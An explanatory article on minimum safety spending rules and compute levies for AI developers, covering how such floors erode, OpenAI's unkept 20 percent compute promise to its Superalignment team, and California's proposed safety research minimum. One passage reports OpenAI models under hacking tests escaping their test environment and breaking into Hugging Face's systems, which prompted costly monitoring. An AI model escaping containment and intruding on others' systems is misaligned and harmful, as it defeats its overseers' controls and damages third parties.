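# Minimum safety spending and compute levies for AI developers, and how such floors erode

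## What a minimum contribution rule is and how it loses force

A minimum contribution rule, or floor, requires a firm to spend or pay at least a stated amount, usually a percentage of a quantity such as its revenue or research budget. Governments have long applied floors to corporate taxpayers, and some have applied them to health insurers and gambling companies. In 2026 several American lawmakers proposed floors for companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI). A few of the proposals would fund AI safety research, while most of the tax bills would fund jobs, retraining or payments to the public. A firm's contribution under such a rule depends on both the percentage and what the firm may leave out of the calculation. Lawmakers can change what may be left out without changing the percentage.

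Under a spending floor, the firm spends the money itself. Josh Becker, a California state senator, announced a bill of this type in October 2026. According to KALW's *California lawmaker to introduce bill establishing safeguards for AI* (2026), major developers would have to devote a percentage of their research to safety, report the spending publicly and undergo independent verification. Under a levy, the firm pays the money to a government or a designated fund. The AI Tax and Work Protection Act, a House bill of August 2026, would tax AI companies on tokens, the small units of text or other data that a language model reads and produces. The revenue would go towards creating jobs to offset layoffs rather than towards safety, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net*. A government can check that a firm has paid a levy, but under a spending floor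 the firm chooses the projects and somebody has to judge whether they count.

A minimum tax is different, although it is also called a floor. It sets the least tax a firm must pay after deductions and credits have reduced its ordinary bill. In the usual version, which Aslam and Coelho (2021) describe in *A Firm Lower Bound*, the firm computes its tax under the ordinary rules and again under a parallel set that may allow fewer deductions, then pays the larger amount. The Internal Revenue Code's *Alternative minimum tax imposed* has the same effect, because it charges the excess of a "tentative minimum tax" over the regular tax. A firm with a tentative minimum of $15 million and a regular tax of $5 million pays an extra $10 million. If its regular tax were $20 million, it would pay nothing extra, whereas a levy would charge it in both cases.

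### The base

The base is the quantity the percentage applies to, and it largely determines who pays. Ramzanali (2026) points out in *34 Ways to Tax AI* that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not profitable and so pay no federal corporate income tax. They would therefore owe nothing today under a percentage of profit, but would owe something under a percentage of revenue. Ramzanali also lists data center electricity, computer equipment and tokens as possible bases.

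Several proposals base the contribution on compute, the processing capacity that developers need to train and run AI models. The economist Albrecht, in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, distinguishes a tax on the stock of chips and data centers from a tax on their use. A developer would pay only the first tax on idle chips.

Aslam and Coelho describe the trade-off between taxing revenue and taxing profit. Revenue is harder to hide, since a firm can shrink its reported profit by understating sales or overstating costs, but only understating sales reduces a tax on revenue. However, a revenue tax doesn't adjust for profit margins. A firm with a margin below 10 percent pays more under a 2 percent tax on revenue than under a 20 percent tax on profit, and a loss-making firm owes the revenue tax even though it has no profit to pay it from. Governments therefore set revenue-based rates low.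 In the 31 countries that used revenue-based minimum taxes in 2018, the average rate was 1.2 percent.

### The arithmetic

For a levy, the calculation is:

> amount owed = rate × (base − exemptions) − credits

A firm below the threshold, the size at which the levy starts to apply, owes nothing. An exemption removes an activity, an asset or a type of firm from the base. A credit reduces the bill after the firm has applied the levy's percentage to the base. The American corporate income tax has the same structure. *Minimum Taxes on Business Income* (Sherlock and Gravelle, 2021) describes it as taxable income times the rate, minus credits.

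A hypothetical developer that spends $10 billion a year on compute would owe $200 million under a 2 percent levy with no exemptions or credits. If lawmakers exempted 40 percent of that spending, perhaps because it serves hospitals or universities, the developer would owe 2 percent of $6 billion, or $120 million. A $60 million credit would then reduce the payment to $60 million. The stated rate would still be 2 percent, but the effective rate, meaning the amount paid divided by total compute spending before exemptions, would be 0.6 percent.

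A credit that looks small deserves at least as much suspicion as an exemption that looks large. Exempting a dollar of compute saves this developer two cents, whereas a dollar of credit saves it a dollar. The $60 million credit therefore reduces the levy by as much as exempting another $3 billion of compute would.

Erosion is a fall in the effective rate while the stated rate stays the same. A levy with an effective rate of 0.6 percent from the start, because its drafters included generous reliefs, is weak but has not eroded. The effective rate can also rise without a change to the stated rate. If lawmakers later repealed the exemption and kept the credit, the developer would owe $140 million and its effective rate would rise to 1.4 percent.

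The measured rate also depends on the denominator. If the $60 million is divided by the $6 billion left after the exemption, the levy appears to collect 1 percent. Real tax statistics have the same problem. Ramzanali cites figures from the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy, a research group, that put effective federal income tax rates at 7.9 percent for Alphabet, 3.6 percent for Meta, 2.4 percent for Microsoft and 1.4 percent for Amazon, against a stated rate of 21 percent. The exact size of these gaps depends on which taxes and income are counted. For 2018, Sherlock and Gravelle report the same institute's estimate of 11 percent for federal tax on the domestic income of 379 profitable large companies. They also report 19 percent from a data set of some 7,000 large firms that includes state, local and foreign taxes.

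For a spending floor, the matching calculation is:

> new spending = rate × (base − exemptions) − reclassified spending

Reclassification means relabeling spending that would have happened anyway so that it counts toward the floor. Suppose a developer has a $10 billion research budget and must spend 2 percent of it, or $200 million, on safety. If it relabels $60 million of ordinary reliability engineering as safety work, it reports $200 million, but only $140 million of that is new spending. This calculation assumes that the developer did no safety work before. Any existing safety work counts toward the floor without relabeling, so the rule adds less new spending, although it may still stop the developer from cutting that work later.

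Economists have measured relabeling under a comparable policy in China, which gave tax cuts to firms whose research and development (R&D) exceeded a set share of their sales. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, found that some firms met the target partly by booking administrative expenses as R&D. In the *American Economic Review* version, their model attributes 24.2 percent of reported R&D to relabeling, so by that estimate most of it was not relabeled. The figure does not carry over directly to a safety floor, because the Chinese policy offered a reward rather than imposing an obligation. Still, the incentive to relabel is much the same, and "safety research" is hardly easier to define than R&D.

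### Capping the credits

A cap limits the share of the bill that credits can offset. Suppose credits may cover at most a quarter of what the developer owes. After the exemption, the developer owes $120 million, so it can use only $30 million of its $60 million credit. It pays $90 million, for an effective rate of 0.9 percent instead of 0.6 percent.

A looser cap may have no effect in an ordinary year. The Congressional Research Service's *The General Business Credit* (2026) describes a limit that lets American corporations use general business credits, of which there are 41, to cancel roughly three-quarters of their regular income tax. Three-quarters of $120 million is $90 million, so the developer's $60 million credit would fit under such a cap. The cap would matter only if credits grew past $90 million, and it would then keep the payment at $30 million or more.

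Caps have two other weaknesses. In the United States, firms can generally carry unused business credits back one year and forward 20, so some of the credits a cap blocks this year may reduce a later bill. A cap on credits also does not limit exemptions. If lawmakers exempted 90 percent of the developer's compute, the bill before credits would be $20 million, and even the strict one-quarter cap would guarantee only $15 million.

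### The jump at a threshold

Thresholds exempt small firms but, depending on their design, can discourage firms from growing past them. Suppose any developer with revenue above $500 million must pay a levy of 2 percent on all its revenue. A developer with exactly $500 million owes nothing, but if it earns one more dollar, it owes $10 million. It would need about $510.2 million in revenue to have as much left after the levy as it had at $500 million, and more than that after counting the cost of making the extra sales.

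Economists call such a jump a notch. *Buenas notches* (Slemrod, 2013) collects examples from existing taxes. An American couple with an income of $30,000 could lose up to $600 of a retirement savings credit by reporting one dollar more. In one zone of Jerusalem in 2010, the municipal property tax rose from 40.68 to 54.70 shekels per square meter once an apartment passed 120 square meters, and the higher rate applied to the entire floor area. Slemrod repeats an anecdote that some people bought two adjacent apartments below the limit and knocked down the wall between them.

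Firms can do the equivalent by splitting into companies that each fall below the line. They can also stay just under it by, say, pushing some December sales into January. In theory, taxpayers should cluster just below a notch and leave a gap just above it, and Kleven and Waseem tested this with Pakistani income tax records. Their paper, *Behavioral Responses to Notches*, contrasts notches with kinks, where only the rate on additional income changes and the incentive to bunch is much weaker. As Slemrod summarizes their results, the self-employed responded strongly, but many wage earners stayed in the range where earning slightly less would have left them better off, presumably because they could not easily adjust their pay. A company that controls its own contracts and invoices looks more like the self-employed.

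The alternative is to charge only the revenue above the threshold. With a 2 percent rate and a $500 million threshold, a developer owes two cents on the first dollar past the threshold, so its bill doesn't jump. Senator Elizabeth Warren proposed a 7 percent minimum tax that worked this way for corporate profits above $100 million. The drawback is that the first $500 million is exempt for every developer, however large, so one with $10 billion in revenue would pay $190 million instead of $200 million.

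Under the excess rule, a developer can still gain by splitting into separate companies. A developer with $1 billion in revenue owes $10 million, while two separate companies with $500 million each owe nothing. To prevent this, the rule has to treat companies under common ownership as one, as American tax law does in places. For example, the limit on business credits includes a $25,000 allowance that the members of a controlled group of corporations must divide among themselves.

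A size threshold is also harder to avoid if exceeding either of two measures is enough to trigger it. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a framework that Anthropic published in June 2026, which concerns safety rules rather than a levy. The framework would apply to developers of very large models whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion.

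### Routes of erosion

There are more ways to weaken a floor than exemptions, credits and thresholds. The table shows the effect of each route separately on the developer with $10 billion of compute and a $200 million bill. The spending floor in the reclassification row is also $200 million.

| Route | What happens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowed base | Lawmakers redefine compute to leave out rented chips, which make up half the total | Owes $100 million |
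| Exemption | Lawmakers excuse a use that accounts for 40 percent of the compute | Owes $120 million |
| Credit | The developer subtracts $60 million from its bill | Owes $140 million |
| Threshold | The developer splits into companies that each fall below the line | Owes nothing |
| Reclassification | The developer relabels $60 million of existing work as safety research | Newly spends $140 million |
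| Amount fixed in a unit that loses value | The law sets a flat $200 million, and prices double over the years | Owes $200 million on $20 billion of compute, or 1 percent |
| Administrative relief | The tax agency issues guidance that lets firms leave out a quarter of their compute | Owes $150 million |
| Movement abroad | The developer shifts $5 billion of its compute to another country | Owes $100 million |

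Only some of these need a vote in the legislature. Agencies can grant relief through technical guidance that few people outside the industry read, and a flat amount loses value without anyone doing anything.

Definitions are a weak point because firms can change what they do to fit them. Slemrod recounts that when Chile taxed cars much more heavily than panel trucks, a panel truck with glass windows and upholstered seats in the back soon came on the market. If a levy covered the compute used to train models but not the compute used to run them, developers would have a reason to classify as much work as possible as running models. Lawmakers also deliberately narrow what a tax covers. The 15 percent minimum tax that Congress enacted in 2022 starts from the profit in a company's financial statements, but *The 15% Corporate Alternative Minimum Tax* (Gravelle 2023) describes adjustments that bring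 this figure closer to taxable income under the ordinary tax.

Some bases are easier to move abroad than others. Aslam and Coelho explain that multinational firms can shift profit on paper by charging low prices to an affiliate in a low-tax country or by borrowing from one. Compute is physical, so moving it requires a data center abroad, though a developer that rents its chips could sign its next contract with a foreign provider.

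Together these reliefs can remove most of the revenue a floor would raise. *Effective Tax Rates, Firm Size and the Global Minimum Tax* (2025) uses company tax returns from 16 countries whose stated rates all exceed 15 percent, and finds that more than a quarter of top firms pay an effective rate below 15 percent. A plain 15 percent minimum on the largest 1 percent of firms would increase corporate tax revenue by 14 percent on average, if firms did not change their behavior. The international minimum tax, at the same rate, would raise only a quarter of that extra revenue because it allows generous deductions and applies to fewer firms.

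### Why lawmakers grant reliefs

Not every relief is a loophole. Foreign tax credits exist so that two countries do not tax the same income twice, and they explain much of what looks like undertaxation. Sherlock and Gravelle find that in 2016 American corporations paid about 10 percentage points less than the 35 percent top rate on their taxable income. Adding back the foreign tax credit raises the effective rate to 32 percent.

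There is also a case for exempting small firms. Complying with a tax is a heavier burden for them, and a threshold spares the tax agency from auditing thousands of companies for little revenue. ITIF's *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* argues that higher costs would discourage smaller firms especially from adopting AI. But thresholds treat nearly identical firms differently. Sherlock and Gravelle ask why a company with $1.9 billion in profit should be any less likely to avoid tax than one with $2.1 billion.

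Governments also want some kinds of investment. Congress created the research credit to encourage research, and a minimum tax that takes the credit back weakens that incentive. Anyone who wants a floor with no reliefs has to accept weaker incentives of this kind.

So the effect of a relief depends largely on what it is for. If the developer's $60 million credit refunds an identical levy already paid abroad, the developer still pays $120 million in total and gains nothing by moving. If the credit rewards the developer's own safety research, the levy partly becomes a spending floor, and its value depends on how much of that research would have happened anyway. A credit for building data centers is harder to defend in a levy meant for safety, since half of what the developer owed after the exemption would go to construction it may already have planned.

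## The one-third target and OpenAI's promise of 20 percent of its compute

In October 2023 a group of AI researchers asked companies and governments to adopt a voluntary spending floor far higher than the 2 percent in the examples above. Their letter appeared a week before an international AI Safety Summit in Britain, as Mukherjee (2023) reported in *Nobel laureate among group of top scientists to pen letter*. *Science* published a version, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, in May 2024. In it, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) called on major technology companies and public funders to put at least one-third of their AI R&D budgets into safety and ethical use. To meet that target, a developer with a $10 billion research budget would have to spend about $3.3 billion.

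### The case for one-third

The authors thought the field was neglecting safety. They cited estimates that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications were about it, while investment in training the most advanced models was tripling every year. They also argued that building bigger models would not fix the problem, because some aspects of reliability improve as models grow but others stay the same or get worse. Until that research is done, a developer has to choose between releasing systems that may be unsafe and falling behind competitors who accept more risk.

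The publication figure is weak evidence about budgets, because companies don't publish everything they do, and one paper may take a few weeks of a researcher's time while another needs a large training run. The figure supports the claim that safety was a small field in 2023, but it doesn't show whether any particular company was spending 1 percent of its budget on safety or 10 percent.

The argument also doesn't single out one-third. The authors' only support for the number is that a third would be "comparable to their funding for AI capabilities", meaning companies' spending on making models more powerful. If a company divides its whole research budget between safety and capabilities, a third for safety is half of what capabilities receives. The two amounts are equal only if another third goes to something else. The authors probably meant rough parity and chose a round number. They also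 acknowledged that they did not know whether technical work could solve these problems in time.

### What would count towards it

Bengio and colleagues did list the research they had in mind. Part of it aims at making AI systems reliably safe:

- overseeing systems that may produce false but convincing answers
- making them behave predictably in new situations
- understanding their inner workings
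- reducing bias and including the values of the people they affect
- preparing for failures so far seen only in theory or in the laboratory, such as a system that interferes with its own shutdown

The rest would help governments and companies manage the remaining risks. It covers tests for dangerous capabilities, tests of whether a system would use them, assessments of risk to society, and defenses against misuse such as cyberattacks.

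This list is broad, and a company could cover much of it with work it was going to do anyway. Almost any developer wants its product to handle unfamiliar inputs, because customers complain when it doesn't, and companies already sell cyber defense. The paper lists topics but has no test for separating safety research from ordinary product development on the same topic, so from the start developers could count product work toward the target by reclassifying it as safety research.

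The one-third target also leaves "AI R&D budget" undefined, and the largest item in a developer's accounts may be the compute for training. Suppose $6 billion of the $10 billion budget pays for that compute. If the company counts it as a production cost instead of R&D, the target falls from $3.3 billion to $1.3 billion.

The target also had no start date, reporting rule or penalty. The same paper called on governments to impose binding duties, including incident reporting, access for outside auditors and legal liability for foreseeable harm, but it left the one-third share as an appeal. According to VentureBeat's *AI godfathers Bengio and Hinton*, the October 2023 letter had asked companies and governments for the same share, so the request barely changed between the letter and the version in *Science*.

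### The wording of OpenAI's promise

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, had already made a numerical promise by the time of the letter. In July 2023 it set up a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever, the company's cofounder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. The team aimed to work out within four years how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It planned to build an automated researcher of roughly human ability and run it on a very large scale, so the work depended on compute. OpenAI said in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem.

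OpenAI left almost every part of that phrase undefined. "Compute" could mean a number of chips, the hours they run or the money they cost. "Secured" could cover only the chips OpenAI was already using in July 2023, or also those it had contracted to receive later. The second reading would make the promise much larger if OpenAI had already signed contracts for most of the compute it would use until 2027.

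"To date" limits the base to the compute OpenAI had secured by the day of the announcement, a detail readers easily missed. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches new team to tackle superintelligence alignment* kept the limit, writing of "today's secured computing power". The South China Morning Post dropped "to date" and wrote of the compute OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which sounds as if it includes later purchases. Leike also used a shorter form when he posted that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

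OpenAI also promised the compute for the problem of aligning superintelligence, not for the Superalignment team specifically. It called that team its "chief" bet but expected many other teams to contribute, so in principle it could count the compute those teams used. It could not easily count its existing safety work on products like ChatGPT, because the announcement described the new team's work as an addition to that.

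The promise was no clearer inside OpenAI. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, quotes a person familiar with the team's work as saying that nobody had set clear metrics for calculating the 20 percent. The team did not know whether it was due 20 percent a year for four years, 5 percent a year for four years, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and most of the compute in the fourth.

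These readings differ in what "compute" means. Suppose OpenAI had 1,000 chips in July 2023. If compute means the chips, the researchers get 200 of them for four years, or 800 chip-years of work. If it means the work those 1,000 chips can do in one year, the researchers get 200 chip-years in total, or 50 a year over four years. The promise could therefore mean either of two amounts, one four times the other. OpenAI published no schedule that would have shown which it meant, and no arrangement for anyone to check.

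### A fixed amount in a growing company

Under either reading, the base is fixed. Bengio and colleagues' one-third would have risen with each year's budget, but OpenAI promised a share of the compute it had on one day. If its total compute tripled every year, the rate Bengio and colleagues gave for investment in training, the promised amount would quickly shrink as a share of the total. The table continues the example of 1,000 chips and assumes that the total increases once a year.

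| Year of the promise | Total compute (chip-years) | Share if safety gets 200 a year | Share if safety gets 50 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 20 percent | 5 percent |
| 2 | 3,000 | 6.7 percent | 1.7 percent |
| 3 | 9,000 | 2.2 percent | 0.6 percent |
| 4 | 27,000 | 0.7 percent | 0.2 percent |
| All four years | 40,000 | 2 percent | 0.5 percent |

A promise of 20 percent of each year's total would have required 8,000 chip-years over the period, ten times the amount under the larger reading and forty times the amount under the smaller one. Slower growth would narrow the gap but not close it. If total compute only doubled each year, 200 chip-years a year would come to 5.3 percent of the four-year total.

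This is erosion without any exemption, credit or relabeling. Growth wears the promise down as inflation does a flat tax, only much faster.

With a fixed amount of compute, a company knows what it is giving up, and researchers can plan around it. The same compute also supports more work over time. Bengio and colleagues estimate that training algorithms were becoming 2.5 times more efficient each year. But the rest of the company benefits from that improvement too, and a fixed amount will cover fewer and fewer of the experiments researchers need to run on the newest models.

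Fixing the base also makes delay attractive. On the smaller reading, OpenAI promised 200 chip-years in total. It could have provided nothing for three years and then met the whole promise with 0.7 percent of its compute in the fourth. On the larger reading, it promised 800 chip-years, which would still have been only 3 percent of its compute that year. The four years run until July 2027, so someone reading the promise literally could argue that OpenAI still has time to meet it.

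### What the team received

OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, ten months after announcing it. Sutskever and Leike had just left, and the company reassigned the team's remaining members, about 25 people.

Kahn spoke to half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, and all of them said it never received close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The company instead gave it a much smaller amount through the ordinary compute budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for more between reviews, but these sources said senior managers routinely refused the team's requests. OpenAI apparently never reserved the promised compute in its budget, so the team had to compete for compute every quarter like everyone else.

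Kahn's sources were anonymous and said they feared losing their jobs or their OpenAI shares. Departing employees had signed agreements that let OpenAI take back shares from anyone who criticized it. People close to a disappointed team may exaggerate how badly management treated it, but these sources had a good deal to lose by talking, and they agreed on the main point.

They disagreed about when the shortage began. Five said that access to compute got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted with other board members to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, and Altman then returned. One said the shortage had existed from the beginning. If the five are right, the decline was partly the result of a power struggle in which the team lost the one leader with enough influence to argue for its share. The sixth person's account would mean that OpenAI was not delivering the promised compute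 even while Sutskever was in favor.

Leike publicly supported part of this account. After he resigned, he posted that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", but he didn't give a percentage.

Two years later, the *New Yorker* published an article on OpenAI by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, which Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) dates to April 2026. According to a summary by the business newsletter Tech Brew, the article reported that the team got only around 1 to 2 percent of OpenAI's compute, on the company's oldest hardware. Because the hardware was old, the team's share of computing power was smaller than that percentage suggests. If the team had 2 percent of the chips and they ran at half the average speed, it had about 1 percent of the computing power.

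Tech Brew does not attribute the figure to a named person or a particular document, and its sources may overlap with Kahn's, so the two reports are not necessarily independent. It is also unclear from the summary what total the percentage refers to. If OpenAI's compute was tripling yearly, the original 1,000 chips would have grown to about 2,500 by May 2024, and 1 to 2 percent of those is 25 to 50 chips. That is far below the 200 chips needed under the larger reading, but the top of the range equals the 50 needed under the smaller one. The evidence that OpenAI fell short of 20 percent a year is fairly strong, but the evidence that it fell short of 5 percent is weaker. If the promise left most of the compute to the fourth year, ten months of low allocations do not show that OpenAI broke it.

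Court proceedings in 2026 added little evidence about whether OpenAI kept its compute promise. Sutskever testified in May, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman, that the Superalignment team's work was the most important at the company "for the long term", according to AI News' *Ilya Sutskever stands by his role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI ouster* (2026). His testimony supports the team's view of its own importance but doesn't settle how much compute it had. The jury sided with Altman, as KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* reports. But the dispute was about whether OpenAI had promised to remain a nonprofit, so the verdict does not clear the company of breaking its compute promise.

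### OpenAI's response

OpenAI did not answer Kahn's request for comment. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, responded publicly to Leike's resignation, thanking him and writing that OpenAI needed to "keep elevating our safety work to match the stakes of each new model". Kahn describes their post as saying that the company would put much more emphasis on testing models under development than on theoretical approaches to controlling future ones. Someone who agrees with that change could defend closing the team, but the change does not explain why the team's requests failed while the promise was still in force.

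Altman was vaguer in 2026. Tech Brew quotes him telling the *New Yorker* that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects". A spending floor would have to distinguish safety projects from safety-adjacent ones.

Another 20 percent figure, easily confused with the earlier one, came out that summer. In July 2026, OpenAI models that the company was testing for hacking skills escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. OpenAI responded with stricter monitoring, which it said had come at "great cost", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI estimated that the monitoring uses compute equal to roughly 20 percent of the inference compute it monitors, meaning the compute used to run models rather than train them. *OpenAI’s safety monitoring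 adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company will not pass this cost on to customers.

The overhead is measured only against the activity being monitored, so if that activity made up a tenth of OpenAI's compute, the overhead would equal 2 percent of the company's total. Monitoring protects against the models OpenAI has now, whereas the 2023 promise was for research on controlling much more capable ones, on top of the company's safety work on current models. The new figure therefore shouldn't be counted as late delivery of that promise.

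Still, this is spending on safety, and it probably does more to prevent another break-in than a research project would. OpenAI also said in September 2026 that it had raised its safety standards and now required stronger evidence of good behavior throughout training. A company can reasonably argue that such safeguards matter more than a fixed research share. Some of the monitoring might fit Bengio and colleagues' list, which includes overseeing AI systems, although they were asking for research, not the running costs of safeguards.

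### Voluntary promises and legal duties

OpenAI chose the percentage, the base and the wording of its promise, and it alone knew how much compute the team received. When managers wanted the chips for something else, they could refuse the team's requests without having to explain why. The public learned of the refusals through resignations and anonymous interviews. A voluntary floor like this depends on continued support from someone powerful inside the company, and by Kahn's account the team no longer had that support after November 2023.

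A legal floor could remove some of these weaknesses. The reporting and verification in Becker's California proposal would have exposed a gap between 20 percent and 2 percent much sooner. But enforcement would not fix a bad formula. If a law required 20 percent of the compute a developer had secured by the day of enactment, a company could comply and still end up in the position shown in the table.

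OpenAI's case is a poor guide to how companies would behave under a law, because it involves one company during an unusual crisis, and breaking the promise carried no fine. A developer facing penalties might meet the requirement in full, or it might comply in name only by relabeling other work as safety, which OpenAI had little need to do. It would also have more reason to lobby over definitions before the law passed. The shortfall doesn't show that the promise was useless either, because nobody knows what the team would have received without it.

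## California's proposal for a legal minimum of safety research

Josh Becker's California bill, the Frontier AI Safety Act, would replace this kind of promise with a legal duty. In October 2026 the senator argued for it by comparing AI to an airplane with a 10 percent chance of crashing. KALW's report gave no required percentage, bill number or text, and no definition of a "major" developer. Becker was hosting a two-day forum where experts discussed what safety research companies do and where the gaps are, so he may not have settled the details. KALW described the bill as already introduced, but the podcast host Rob Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, says the legislature returns on December 7, so Becker had probably only announced it.

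The missing base matters as much as the missing percentage, because "a percentage of their research" could refer to money, researchers or compute. A developer might spend $10 billion a year on research, with $2 billion paying for 1,000 researchers and $8 billion for compute. If it assigned 100 researchers to safety and gave them 2 percent of the compute, safety would have 10 percent of the researchers but only 3.6 percent of the money. Under a 5 percent floor, the developer would comply if the law counted researchers, but not if it counted compute or money. A floor based on headcount would have done little for OpenAI's Superalignment team, which was short of compute.

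Governor Gavin Newsom published his own plan, drawn up with outside experts, on November 18. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) lists its main proposals: state safety standards, independent testing, emergency shutdowns, and a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors. The list does not include a spending minimum. *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations* (Leathley, 2026) reports that Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs an Assembly committee that oversees AI, has promised a "comprehensive" package, so Becker's idea could still be included in the new session's bills.

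Wiblin points out that a law passed in 2027 would ordinarily take effect in January 2028. An urgency measure takes effect as soon as the governor signs it, but it needs two-thirds of both houses. A floor passed as an ordinary bill would give developers months to reorganize their accounts before the first report was due.

### What counts as safety research

Bengio and colleagues listed safety topics but gave no test for telling safety research from product development. A law would need one, because a lot of a developer's work serves both purposes. Suppose a developer with a $10 billion research budget spends $100 million on work that nearly everyone would call safety research, such as studying whether models deceive the people overseeing them. It also pays for the four activities in the table. All amounts are invented.

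| Activity | Cost | Reason to count it | Reason to leave it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training models to follow instructions | $300 million | People cannot control a model that ignores them | Customers would not buy such a model |
| Content filters in products | $150 million | They block help with building weapons | They also protect the brand, and running them is not research |
| Cybersecurity staff | $200 million | They stop thieves from copying a dangerous model | Every large company employs them |
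| Interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings | $50 million | It may reveal dangerous behavior before it causes harm | It also helps engineers improve products |

The developer spends 1 percent of its budget on safety if the regulator counts none of the four, and 8 percent if it counts all of them. A 2 percent floor would require another $100 million under the narrow definition and nothing under the broad one. An 8 percent floor under the broad definition would sound much stricter than a 1 percent floor under the narrow one, but neither would require any new spending.

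Instruction training is the clearest case of work whose status has changed. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published a method in which people compare pairs of a system's outputs and the system learns to produce what they prefer. They were partly trying to solve the safety problem of how to give a machine a goal that nobody can write down exactly. The same method later helped turn language models into usable chatbots. Counting it as safety research made sense in 2017, but doing so now would let a developer meet much of its floor with work it needs to do anyway to finish its product. A law could exclude methods that developers already use routinely in commercial models, though somebody would have to keep the list of excluded methods current.

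The word "research" is more useful than the word "safety" for deciding which spending on content filters counts toward the minimum. Designing a filter that withstands a new kind of attack is research, but running it on every conversation is an operating cost. The federal research credit similarly excludes routine quality-control testing. But a strict research rule would also exclude the monitoring OpenAI added after its models broke into Hugging Face.

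Most cybersecurity staff protect payroll records and customer data as well as AI models, so the developer would have to divide their hours between safety and other work. Hours spent guarding a model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy, could reasonably count as safety work. Hours spent designing test environments that models cannot escape could also count, at least where the design involves solving a new problem. But employees and their managers fill in the time sheets, and they know that reporting more safety hours helps the company.

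Interpretability research should count in full, even when it improves products. A tool for finding hidden flaws is no less useful for safety if engineers also use it to fix ordinary bugs. A rule that excluded commercially useful research would push developers towards projects with no commercial use. However, developers might have paid for the interpretability work anyway, so counting it may add little new spending.

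Ideally, the test would be whether the developer would have done the work without the law, but no auditor can observe that. A list of topics is easier to check, but a developer can fit a lot of ordinary work under a heading like "robustness". A test of purpose depends on what the company writes about its own motives. A workable law would probably combine a short list of topics with an exclusion for routine operations, and regulators would probably have to accept some relabeling, as American regulators have had to with health insurers.

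### Checking the figures

California has already enacted part of what verifying a spending floor would require. Random Lengths News describes two recently signed laws: SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organizations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence. Both concern the systems' safety or legal compliance. To verify a spending floor, auditors would have to check payroll, time sheets and compute logs, and judge whether projects labeled "alignment" are in fact alignment research. Few people can do both, and Wiblin says there are already too few qualified evaluators to audit every laboratory in depth.

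The developers' suggestions to Newsom would help here, though they were made for a different purpose. The Russian technology site iXBT summarized them in *Anthropic и OpenAI предложили разные способы остановки опасных ИИ* (2026). OpenAI wanted to separate technical evaluations from yearly compliance audits. Under a floor, accountants could check the totals every year while technical reviewers examined a sample of projects. Anthropic proposed paying evaluators from a common state-run fund, so that none would depend on payments from the company it was checking. If developers had to pay into that fund, their contributions would be a small levy.

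Under Newsom's plan, according to Wiblin, developers would also report every quarter how they divide their compute, including how much goes to AI systems doing AI research, and the state could cap that share. A regulator could use the same reports to calculate a floor on safety compute as a share of the total. Wiblin warns that companies may relabel work to get around the cap. With both rules in place, a developer would want to count less work as "AI research" and more as "safety research." Automated safety research, which was the Superalignment team's whole plan, belongs in both categories. If the law exempted safety work from the cap, a developer could label work too generously as safety research, both to avoid the cap and to meet the floor.

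The total research budget is easier to verify for a publicly traded company. Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, as the Los Angeles Times' *Elon abandons Trump, but AI marches on* (2026) reports. American accounting rules require companies to disclose their total research and development expense, but not how much of it goes to safety. If the legal minimum were a share of the research budget, auditors would therefore already have examined the total, and the argument would be about how much of it counts as safety research.

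Becker also wants developers to publish their figures. SB 53, the frontier AI law California passed in 2025, protects companies more by exempting reports of critical safety incidents, and of risks from developers' internal use of their models, from the state's public records law. Publishing a percentage would reveal few commercial secrets, and outsiders could see if it fell from one year to the next. But unless the developer also published a list of projects, they could not tell whether it had reached that percentage by relabeling other work as safety research.

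Under SB 53, the attorney general can seek at most $1 million per violation. A fine of that size would be much cheaper than compliance for a developer $100 million short of its spending floor. A law could instead impose a levy that makes the developer pay the whole shortfall, and perhaps more, into a research fund, so that it would gain nothing by underspending.

Federal law could also remove part of the system. In November 2026, Baker Botts described a draft federal bill by Anthropic that would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. The bill would not override a spending minimum, as described, but it might override Becker's reporting and verification rules. Without those rules, the state would have to trust what each company says. Wiblin thinks Congress is increasingly unlikely to override California's AI rules and expects the courts to be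 the bigger threat.

### A tax credit instead of a minimum

Governments could pay developers to do more safety research rather than require it. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, proposed this at the federal level in March 2025. ARI's *AI Security Tax Incentive* would let a developer subtract 25 percent of its qualifying spending from its tax bill. ARI cited the end of the Superalignment team as an example of commercial pressure overriding safety.

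The credit would cover eight areas:

- AI governance
- AI security
- AI safety, meaning robustness and fail-safe mechanisms
- bias and fairness
- AI alignment
- transparency, including interpretability
- data privacy
- human-AI collaboration

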